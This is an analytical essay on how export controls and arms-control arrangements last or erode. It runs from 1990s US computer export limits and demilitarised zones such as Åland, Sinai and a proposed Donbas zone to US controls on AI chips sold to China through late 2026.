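American export rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell any computer above the limit. The training-compute thresholds in AI laws instead count the total operations used to train a model.

From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Close allies needed no licence, while Iran, North Korea and a few others could buy practically nothing. The dispute was over a middle group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table uses McLoughlin and Fergusson's figures, which from 1996 on apply to civilian buyers in this middle group.

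| Decision | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Military buyers had a lower limit, which started at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996. The distinction between military and civilian buyers was hard to enforce. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and moving them to a commercial centre took two years of negotiations. Washington dropped the distinction in August 2000.

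Between January 1996 and January 2002, the civilian limit doubled about every 15 months. Chips improved more slowly, but manufacturers were also putting more of them into each machine.

### Faster processors and linked machines

The government based the later limits on what companies were about to sell. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Officials expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. In January 2002 they raised it to 190,000 because a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would come close to that level. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so some were faster than machines that had needed a licence for China in 1996.

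Buyers could also link many slow computers into a cluster. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2000) that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit was 28,000. On paper, 20 computers of 3,500 MTOPS each would reach that total, and none would need a licence. A computer centre in India was advertising its own cluster design, even though the US government had listed the centre as a buyer that might divert technology to weapons programmes.

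A cluster can be much less useful than a single machine with the same rating. Its processors must exchange data over a network, which slows any problem that does not divide into independent parts. Experts at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. The MTOPS rating reflected very little of this, because it depended mainly on the processor's clock rate and left out the speed of memory and connections. Even in 1997, experts found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

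### What did the auditors find?

A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress. It had to cover whether other countries made such computers, the computers' military uses, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. The justification for the August 2000 increase discussed only 22 of 172 known military uses, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) criticised the next one for similar omissions.

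The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was the hardest to defend. The president's report named ten companies that would supposedly be making 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted them for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was doing so. Defense Department officials admitted they had based the level on the market and on what they thought they could control, rather than on military uses. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the department's own military computing needs. The United States also knew little about how buyers were using the computers it had already sold, with more than 700 required inspections in China still to be done.

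The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but argued that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. GAO replied that a Defense Department study had found clusters inferior to single machines. This seems to conflict with GAO's conclusion in 2000 that clusters made the controls ineffective. The two can both be true if a control slows a rival without stopping it, since a laboratory that has to build and run its own cluster loses time. The Defense Department had not completed the security studies that might have shown how much time, which was the important question.

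The United States raised its limit to 190,000 without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, whose limit was still 28,000. A single member's objection could block a sale to the Soviet Union under CoCom, but Wassenaar gave its members no such veto, so American companies could freely export computers that their Japanese and European competitors needed a licence to sell abroad. The other members later raised their limit to 190,000 too.

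In December 2005 Wassenaar replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (one teraflop is a trillion calculations a second). The new measure counts only the high-precision additions and multiplications that scientific simulations need, and it gives ordinary processors less weight than specialised ones. This made it a better guide to military usefulness, but ordinary products kept getting faster. The US Bureau of Industry and Security raised the new limit in 2016, and its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) revised the related rules again.

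### A lost adversary and a common technology

The controls eroded partly because the Soviet threat disappeared and partly because fast computers became common. CoCom lifted controls on the Apple II and other small computers between 1985 and 1988, while the Soviet Union was still the main adversary and the allies were tightening enforcement, so the spread of the technology better explains that change. The cuts to the control list in 1990 and 1991 were mainly political, because computers had not improved enough in two years to justify removing two-thirds of a list that also covered many other goods.

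Concern about China was growing when the United States made its later increases to the limit, so a disappearing adversary cannot explain them. In May 1999 a U.S. House committee reported that Chinese users were clustering slower American computers and using some machines for military purposes. The president then raised the limit five times in less than three years.

Cheap processors and clusters explain much of this, but so does pressure from computer companies. An industry coalition prompted the increase to 190,000 with a letter warning that foreign competitors would otherwise take the market. Yet Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India in 2001. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* likewise found that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the middle group of countries. The ability to assemble fast systems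 from ordinary parts had spread much more than the ability to manufacture supercomputers.

Governments can lift controls with little loss when an adversary disappears. If the adversary remains but the technology spreads, they can raise the limit to a level they can still enforce, or control something scarcer, such as production equipment. Washington mostly raised the limit. That may have preserved a lead in the fastest machines, but it could not keep a rival's computing power below a fixed danger threshold. In 2001, when the limit was 85,000 MTOPS, the US Department of Energy concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

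## What makes such arrangements last?

The ban on fortifying the Åland Islands, an archipelago in the Baltic Sea, dates from 1856 and still applies. The formula for limiting tanks in Europe was out of date within a year of its signing, and the United States had to raise its limit on computer exports five times in less than three years. Researchers have tried to explain these differences in how long arrangements last by the rivals' aims, the military balance, and the clauses that allow an agreement to change.

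### The rivals and the land between them

In *Buffer zones*, Menon and Snyder studied the history of buffers between major powers to find out when they stabilise a region. Snyder later summarised their conditions in the Boston Review. A buffer does better if its land is easy to defend, its people are united, its government works and has a coherent strategy, and its army can inflict serious losses on an invader. It also helps if the powers on either side are good at defending themselves but have limited means to attack, and if their policies towards the buffer are fairly compatible. In some cases, a formal agreement between them also helped.

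The successful examples are all countries. Switzerland had its mountains, a capable army and strict neutrality. Austria after 1955 relied much more on outsiders, who recognised its neutrality and had paid for much of its recovery. Cold War Finland was known for fighting hard, and neither bloc had much to gain by disturbing it.

None of these countries met every condition, and they did not all meet the same ones. This makes the list hard to test, because almost any buffer will meet some conditions and lack others, whether it survives or falls. The collapses are more informative. Buffers typically failed when a wider rivalry outweighed the benefits of keeping them. Belgium was in the way of a German attack on France in 1914, and Thailand was later in the way of Japan's advance towards Indonesian oil.

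An empty strip has no people or government, so only the conditions about the powers on either side apply to demilitarised zones. The condition that those powers have compatible aims fits the record well. Egypt and Israel had compatible aims after 1979 but not in 1967, and Germany and France did not have them in 1936. The condition that the powers have limited means to attack fits less well, because Israel had conquered all of Sinai in six days and kept a powerful army after 1979, yet the peace held.

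### Does arms control need a constant balance?

In *Conventional arms control agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) studies what he calls adversarial conventional arms control, meaning binding limits on non-nuclear forces between rivals. He argues that such agreements freeze the existing situation and adapt poorly once it shifts. This could explain why they fail, but his evidence for it is indirect.

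In his thesis, Lippert examines 29 European agreements from 1919 to 2015 to find out when the stronger side accepts a smaller military lead. Depending on the agreement, he measures the status quo by the ratio of forces, an index of national power or the front line. He then codes three conditions as present or absent: the stronger side sees the wider political order as stable, it sees the balance with its rival as dangerously unstable, and it cannot afford to keep its lead. He expects the stronger side to give up part of its lead if it cannot afford to keep it and at least one of the other two conditions holds.

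The stronger side kept its lead in 22 of the 29 agreements. In the other seven it accepted a smaller lead or parity, but never inferiority. Lippert's model predicts 23 of the 29 outcomes correctly, only one more than guessing "no change" every time. Its condition about money also predicts 23 on its own. By Lippert's coding, the stronger side gave something up in five of the nine cases where money was short and in two of the other 20. Those two, a British naval agreement with Germany in 1935 and the 2008 ceasefire in Georgia, contradict his claim that the stronger side makes concessions only when money is short.

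These findings concern how agreements begin. Lippert says he did not examine whether changing the status quo makes agreements last longer, so the 22 cases can't show that a constant balance makes them last. But the cases do suggest why problems arise later. If negotiators write the current balance into a treaty, the treaty will fit badly once the balance changes.

His 2024 article does examine the success of 22 agreements. He scores each from 0 to 1 according to how long it lasted, whether it still applies, and whether the parties went to war and why. Thirteen score 1, meaning full success, four score 0, and five fall in between. The table shows the number of full successes, based on his codes.

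| Feature of the agreement | Full successes with it | Full successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide limits on troops or weapons | 3 of 9 | 10 of 13 |
| A demilitarised area | 11 of 16 | 2 of 6 |
| Substantial powers for an outside body | 8 of 10 | 5 of 12 |

Nationwide limits have the worst record, as one would expect if arrangements fail because the military balance changes. A cap on all of a country's tanks goes out of date when alliances shift or a new weapon makes tanks less important, but a rule about one island may still suit everyone.

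But there are only 22 cases, and the features overlap. Some of the scores are also generous. Lippert gives the Georgian ceasefire full marks although the EU's monitors work mostly on one side of the line. He also accepts that the settlements after the Second World War succeeded mainly for reasons unrelated to arms control. In the conclusion to his thesis, which describes 19 agreements, he finds no causal link between demilitarised areas and success. The table therefore supports a suspicion about nationwide limits more strongly than it supports recommending zones.

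### Fixed terms and renegotiation

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos treats a fixed term as a kind of insurance. Her article *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) formally models states that expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided. If they sign permanently, one of them may be stuck with a poor share. If they sign for a limited period, they can later correct the shares using what they have learned, but they have to bargain again. A fixed term is most useful when the division is very uncertain, though less so when outside events affect the results so much that nobody can tell what the agreement itself has done.

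Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up the right to nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 had no end date. Italy and other countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent commitment, partly because they did not know how inspections would affect their civil nuclear industries. The final treaty had a term of 25 years and a review conference after the first five. In 1995, after seeing how the treaty worked in practice, the parties extended it indefinitely.

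In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos tests her ideas about treaty design on a random sample of 234 agreements covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to choose a fixed term when they were more uncertain about the future. This is good evidence about why states write fixed-term clauses, but much weaker evidence about whether the clauses keep rivals at peace, since only about a fifth of the sample concerns security.

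In Koremenos's model, the end of an agreement's term is a chance to renegotiate with better information. The limits in the Iran deal were due to expire on set dates, but the parties had not agreed to negotiate replacements, so Iran could gain by waiting.

### Changed circumstances in treaty law

A state that finds a treaty out of date can sometimes appeal to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969. It allows withdrawal after a "fundamental change of circumstances", but only if:

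- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

A state cannot use Article 62 if the treaty establishes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change in circumstances. It must normally also notify the other parties and give them at least three months to object.

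The International Court of Justice has made it hard for states to escape a treaty by arguing that circumstances have changed. In 1973 it rejected Iceland's argument that changes in fishing had released it from an agreement to let the court hear disputes over its fishing limits. In 1997 Hungary argued that the end of communism, among other changes, had released it from a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. The court disagreed and said that the stability of treaties requires states to use this argument only in exceptional cases.

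Russia's case against the conventional forces treaty was weaker than it might seem, even though the division of Europe into two blocs was plainly part of the treaty's basis. The Warsaw Pact was already falling apart when the parties signed in November 1990, so it would be hard to call its end unforeseen. Its end also left Russia's obligations much as they were, since Russia still had to keep its tanks below a fixed number and the change was in the number on the other side. Article 62 is a poor fit for arms control even when circumstances really have changed, because it concerns the burden of an obligation, while a government in an arms race cares about the balance.

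Withdrawal clauses are much easier to use. The conventional forces treaty let a party leave with 150 days' notice if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice period gave the other parties a little warning and a last chance to negotiate, but in 2007 Russia suspended its participation instead, which the treaty did not provide for.

States can also drop an outdated rule if no other party objects. Lippert notes that in September 1990 Finland declared the limits in its 1947 peace treaty void. Germany was about to reunify, the Soviet Union was in decline, and no signatory was willing to dispute the size of Finland's army.

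### The price of easy revision

Scheduled reviews let the parties update an agreement before anyone has to break it. Egypt and Israel updated theirs without a scheduled review when they agreed to allow more Egyptian troops in Sinai. But a state that knows it can reopen the terms may do so whenever it wants better ones.

In the earlier example, the attacker's growing strength raised what it could expect from war to 40, but the settlement gave the attacker only 35. Suppose the neighbour offers 6 more at a review. The attacker then has 41 and stays at peace, and the neighbour has 59 instead of the 30 it would expect from war. The concession is worth making if the attacker's claim to be stronger is true, but if the attacker is bluffing, the neighbour gives up 6 unnecessarily.

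The neighbour gains 29 by conceding to a true claim and loses 6 by conceding to a false one, so it should concede whenever it thinks the claim has more than about a 17% chance of being true. A weak attacker can work this out too, which gives it a strong incentive to bluff. After five such concessions, the neighbour's share would fall from 65 to 35. Refusing every time is also dangerous, since one of the claims may be true.

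The best protection is probably to tie revision to facts that both sides can check, such as troop counts, and to require both sides' consent. Fixed review dates also limit how often a state can make demands. These measures don't help much if the stronger side is willing to fight when the other refuses its demands.

Russia's behaviour before 2022 can support either side of this argument. Lippert (2024) argues in *How conventional arms control failures caused the Russo-Ukraine War* that Russia tried to adjust the old agreements or make new ones as NATO grew stronger, and chose war when that failed. On this view, more flexible agreements might have prevented the invasion. But Lippert also notes that Russia's proposals of December 2021 would have restricted NATO and the United States far more than Russia. A review conference would probably have failed to reach agreement on those demands. The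 adapted treaty of 1999 is a better example of a missed chance, because all the parties had signed it.

### Åland

The Åland Islands are a Swedish-speaking part of Finland that lies across the sea approaches to Stockholm. Russia took them from Sweden in 1809, along with the rest of Finland, and built a fortress at Bomarsund. British and French forces destroyed it in 1854, during the Crimean War. In 1856 Russia promised Britain and France that it would neither fortify the islands nor keep a military or naval base there.

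Russia fortified the demilitarised Åland Islands during the First World War, when Britain and France were its allies and had no wish to stop it. After Finland became independent in 1917, most islanders wanted to join Sweden. The League of Nations gave the islands to Finland in 1921, with guarantees of self-government, and ten states signed a new convention that made them neutral as well as demilitarised. Soviet Russia did not sign, but in 1940 the Soviet Union made its own agreement with Finland, which let it keep a consulate on the islands to check compliance. The 1947 peace treaty confirmed the demilitarisation.

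Finland sent troops to the Åland Islands in the Second World War and removed them afterwards. Lippert points out that the convention permitted this. It allowed Finland to lay mines in the surrounding waters during a Baltic war and to act against an attack on the zone, so Finland did not have to choose between defending the islands and keeping the treaty. In this sense the arrangement survived the war, although there were soldiers on the islands for part of it.

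The islands also suited a lasting ban. Sweden, Russia and Finland each had more to fear from another country's guns there than to gain from placing its own. The ban covered a small area and did not restrict national armies elsewhere, and the islanders came to see it as part of their identity. Luck also helped, since Germany planned to seize the islands in 1944 but dropped the idea.

Åland is the clearest example of arms control surviving changes in the status quo. Since 1856 the islands have changed hands, and the Russian Empire, the League of Nations and the Soviet Union have all disappeared. Under its terms, the 1921 convention stays in force whatever changes take place in the Baltic. That provision could not have bound a government determined to ignore it, but it made changed circumstances a much weaker excuse for doing so.

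Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden followed in 2024, so all ten states that signed the 1921 convention are now members, and the ban no longer separates rivals among them. Russia remains a rival, and its rights come from the later treaties. Critics in Finland argue that Russia could seize the undefended islands, which lie beside vital shipping routes, before Finnish troops arrived. Some also want the Russian consulate closed. Supporters of the ban reply that Finland may already defend the islands in an emergency, and that breaking old treaties would give Russia a grievance for little military gain. When Finland joined NATO, its government said that membership did not affect the islands' status.

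The critics are right that the original purpose has largely gone. But Finland can prepare to move troops in quickly without abandoning the ban, and keeping it has little downside as long as those troops would arrive in time. If Finland came to doubt that they would, the case for keeping the islands demilitarised would be much weaker.

### A demilitarised Donbas

The proposed zone in Donbas, the eastern Ukrainian region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk, would begin in much worse conditions. In December 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, published a draft that included a free economic zone in the Ukrainian-held part, according to Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở" với Nga?* ("Did Ukraine's president break a 'lucrative' deal with Russia?", 2026). Both armies would withdraw by an agreed distance, and international forces would keep them from returning. Ukrainians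 would have to approve the zone in a referendum held after a ceasefire of at least 60 days.

The United States revived the idea of a demilitarized zone in Donbas in October 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. proposed demilitarized zones in Donbas and on Kinburn Spit* (2026) reports that Washington also suggested one on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of land on the Black Sea coast. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) cites The Economist's account of a wider bargain in which Ukraine would give up its bid for NATO membership in return for investment and a place in the European Union, and sanctions on Russia would be eased. In mid-November, Zelensky told reporters about a plan for Donetsk and Luhansk that he said nobody had raised before, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026).

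Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 November brought no breakthrough. Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk and wanted to discuss Europe's security order rather than a ceasefire (Zoria, *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Two days later the American envoy Steve Witkoff said the sides had agreed to another round, with Europeans taking part (Meduza, *After meeting with Putin, Witkoff says new round of peace talks agreed*, 2026). In early December that round had no date or place, according to Fakti.bg's *Witkoff*, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the negotiations had "not been productive". The envoys did meet the British, French and German security advisers that week, and Witkoff called the discussion fruitful (Infostart, *Előrelépést értek el*, 2026).

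The main problem is that the two sides' aims are still incompatible. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed in November that Russia, Ukraine and the United States had accepted a demilitarised zone in late 2025, before an alleged drone attack on Vladimir Putin's residence ruined the deal. His claim is hard to believe, since Soha also reports that territory was one of the two big issues still unresolved in the draft at that time.

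The location is unusual too. In most of the agreements Lippert studied, existing battle lines determined where the buffer went. A zone in the part of Donetsk that Ukraine still holds would lie entirely behind Ukraine's front line, so Ukraine would give up fortified ground that Russia had failed to take. The strip is about 64 km wide. The column from the earlier examples would cross it in a little over three hours, but the defender needed four to confirm an attack and decide what to do. The strip is also only about 80 km long, on a front of more than 1,000 km, so Russia could attack elsewhere.

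Outside guarantees could make up for some of this. UNIAN's *Trump's Special Representative Revealed Details of Negotiations to End the War* reports that Washington has asked Moscow to accept guarantees modelled on Articles 4 and 5 of the NATO treaty, which cover consultation and mutual defence. Russia rejects foreign troops in Ukraine, so the guarantors could only promise to help after an attack, as Britain did at Locarno. The same report mentions easing sanctions gradually and restoring them after a breach. This is promising because Russia would have something to lose every year, as Egypt does with its American aid. But Russia has already kept fighting under heavy sanctions for more than four years.

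Lippert would code a monitored zone in Donbas the same way as the Minsk agreements, with a demilitarised area, an outside monitor, a great-power rivalry and no nationwide limits. Kosovo and Georgia have the same codes but count as successes. Lippert suggests that Russia was largely satisfied with the outcome in Georgia but saw losing influence over Ukraine as too threatening. If he is right, better drafting alone would not save a Donbas zone, because Russia would also have to come to prefer the settlement to more fighting.

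While Joe Biden was president, Snyder argued in the Boston Review that a military stalemate might hold without any formal agreement, provided the West kept supplying Ukraine's defences. Ukraine would not have to abandon its fortifications, but the two armies would face each other with no buffer. The fighting since then shows that people can go on being killed for years even when the front line barely moves.

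### The conditions and the cases

In the table, "mixed" means the evidence conflicts or the answer changed over time. The column on preferences matches the results best, but it is also the easiest to fill in with hindsight, because a state's preferences often become clear only after it has kept or broken an agreement. The Åland and Sinai cases show that a changing situation does not reliably predict failure.

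| Arrangement | Did the main parties prefer the terms to breaking them? | Did the original circumstances last? | Was anyone ready to respond to a serious breach? | Did the parties revise the terms successfully? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland, 1925–36 | No | No | No | No | Collapsed |
| Korea, since 1953 | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | Mixed | No return to full-scale war, but the zone has eroded |
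| Sinai, 1957–67 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed: Israel over the strait, nobody for the UN force | No | Collapsed |
| Golan, since 1974 | Mixed: yes until 2024 | Mixed: yes until 2024 | No | No, though talks have come close | Quiet for 50 years, then occupied |
| Sinai, since 1979 | Yes, with recent doubts | No | Mixed | Yes | Peace has held |
| Conventional forces in Europe, 1990–2023 | Mixed: Russia left | No | No | Mixed: yes in 1996, no after 1999 | Limits lapsed |
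| Iran deal, from 2015 | Mixed: the United States left | Mixed | Mixed: snapback came late | No | Collapsed |
| Åland, since 1856 | Mostly yes | No | Mixed | Yes | Still demilitarised, after wartime interruptions |
| Donbas, proposed | No sign of it yet | Not applicable | Disputed | Not applicable | No agreement by early December 2026 |

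## Do controls on AI chips preserve a lead over China?

Every arrangement in that table except the proposal for Donbas had the main parties' consent at some point. China never consented to the limits the United States has placed on its supply of AI chips since October 2022. These controls are an imposed capability buffer, much like CoCom's embargo on computers. China breaks no promise when it looks for a way around them, and it has no obligation to admit inspectors.

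The buffer also has no defined end point. The Iran negotiators knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb takes, so they could express their buffer in months. Nobody has agreed on an AI capability that China must not reach, so American officials have instead measured the buffer as their country's lead over China.

### Chips, memory and lithography machines

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American law applies to these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for certain foreign goods made with American software or equipment.

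The fastest AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and keeps it from waiting for data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, extended them to this memory in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

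A factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make the most advanced chips efficiently, and only ASML sells them. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship one to China. In *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, Suri (2026) calls advanced lithography the "most acute chokepoint" in China's supply chain. Chinese factories can print fairly fine patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. Suri also describes "wafer bridges", in which a company splits the production of advanced chips between several buildings to avoid controls that apply to particular factories or tools.

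The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered both chips and the equipment for making them. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce the most advanced chips. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most applications to export to China. The United States acted alone, though BIS promised to switch to multilateral controls if its partners adopted them.

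The controls all took effect within two weeks. Companies complained about the lack of notice, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, which is how many trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's H100.

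The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, a limit set out in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). That speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that had slower connections and were legal to sell in China. BIS came to believe that these chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

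In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, kept the limit of 4,800 and added a second limit. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, its announcement, said the addition would "preempt future workarounds". Officials worried that Chinese companies would buy larger numbers of weaker chips, much as Chinese users had linked slower American computers in the 1990s. But as CSET explains, simply lowering the limit to 1,600 would also have caught old data-centre chips and gaming chips. BIS therefore used performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to pick out modern designs. A data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92.

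The table applies both tests to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Total performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | Caught by the 2022 limits? | Caught by the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. BIS had also created a quick 25-day review for chips just below the new limits, which applied to data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls just below both thresholds. Neither threshold measured memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a trained model, and the H20's memory is fast. The old MTOPS rating didn't measure memory speed either.

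The Biden administration expected to revise the rules every year. Annual revisions would keep up with new products, but they also gave Nvidia published limits to design under and about a year to sell the resulting chips before the limits changed.

### How large a lead did Washington want?

Three weeks before the 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for export controls and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

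Unlike a sliding scale, a fixed limit on chip performance such as 4,800 leaves a rival that depends on imports further behind every year, as CoCom's computer limits did between revisions. But the goal of a lead "as large as possible" gives officials no way to tell when the lead is large enough, or when a further restriction would do more harm than good.

In the rule itself, BIS gave a narrower justification, which was to keep advanced computing out of Chinese nuclear weapons design, missile development, military planning and mass surveillance. These aims would justify a limit based on what weapons designers need, and that limit would not have to change when American companies make progress.

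In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the controls worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies would get chips almost freely, most other countries would face caps, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would remain shut out. The controls were now partly meant to reward good security. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, destinations that accepted safety and security conditions would get access to large clusters of chips and the most advanced American models.

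Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month BIS, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule. The new administration wanted other countries to build on American technology and saw the caps as an obstacle. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Washington cleared the chip for China again within a few months, but by then Beijing was less interested. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reported that China had banned its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and that Nvidia's share of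 the Chinese market had fallen from a high of 95% to almost nothing.

In December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores about 16,000, more than three times the limit. BIS made this official in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that American customers received, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through. The cap and the checks on buyers have a security purpose, but the tariff raises money without making the chips any less useful to a weapons designer.

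Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Selling the H200 while withholding newer chips was in effect a return to the sliding scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had concluded that this could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead.

The sales went slowly. By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing and Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. That would be 80,000 chips if all were H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Republic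 World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law those chips had already reached China.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

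### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in another country and sending its data over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as direct sales to China fell, partly because data centres in those countries were serving Chinese customers.

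On 16 November 2026, the day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS posted a rule to stop this. It took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre anywhere that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), this is about 750 H100s or H200s. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China.

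BIS claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since the 2023 rule, which restricted exports "for an entity" based in China. That claim is hard to reconcile with how people understood the rule at the time. CSET wrote in 2023 that Chinese companies would still be able to rent advanced chips from foreign cloud providers, and BIS itself asked for public comments that year on the risks of these services.

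The new limit is also small compared with the sales Washington had been licensing. The chips waiting in Hong Kong would fill 800 data centres at the limit of 750 chips each. Both policies involve licences, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but scrutinising 750 chips in Malaysia while approving several hundred thousand for China is odd. The reason may be that rented chips include Nvidia's newer Blackwell family, which Washington never agreed to sell to China.

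The rule will be hard to enforce. Even if BIS could verify a chip's location, that would not show who was using it remotely, so BIS has to rely on data centres to find out who owns their customers.

### How large is the lead?

The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump approved it and two generations behind by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The gap between the best American and Chinese chips is less clear. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware judged that Huawei's Ascend 910C was still slower than Nvidia's chips but increasingly good enough for national and commercial use.

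How easily Beijing could turn away the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong depends on how many chips China makes, as well as how good they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories make a million AI chips a year and that each does a quarter of the work of an H200. The chips in Hong Kong would then equal more than two years of Chinese production. If the factories made four million a year, they would equal about seven months of production, and Beijing could turn them away much more easily.

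A large lead in computing power can also mean only a short lead in time. Suppose that the computing power behind the best models quadruples every year, and that American developers have eight times as much as Chinese developers. China is then 18 months behind, if nothing else matters. A very large shipment of chips that doubled China's supply would cut the lag to 12 months, a reduction of only six months but a third of the original lead.

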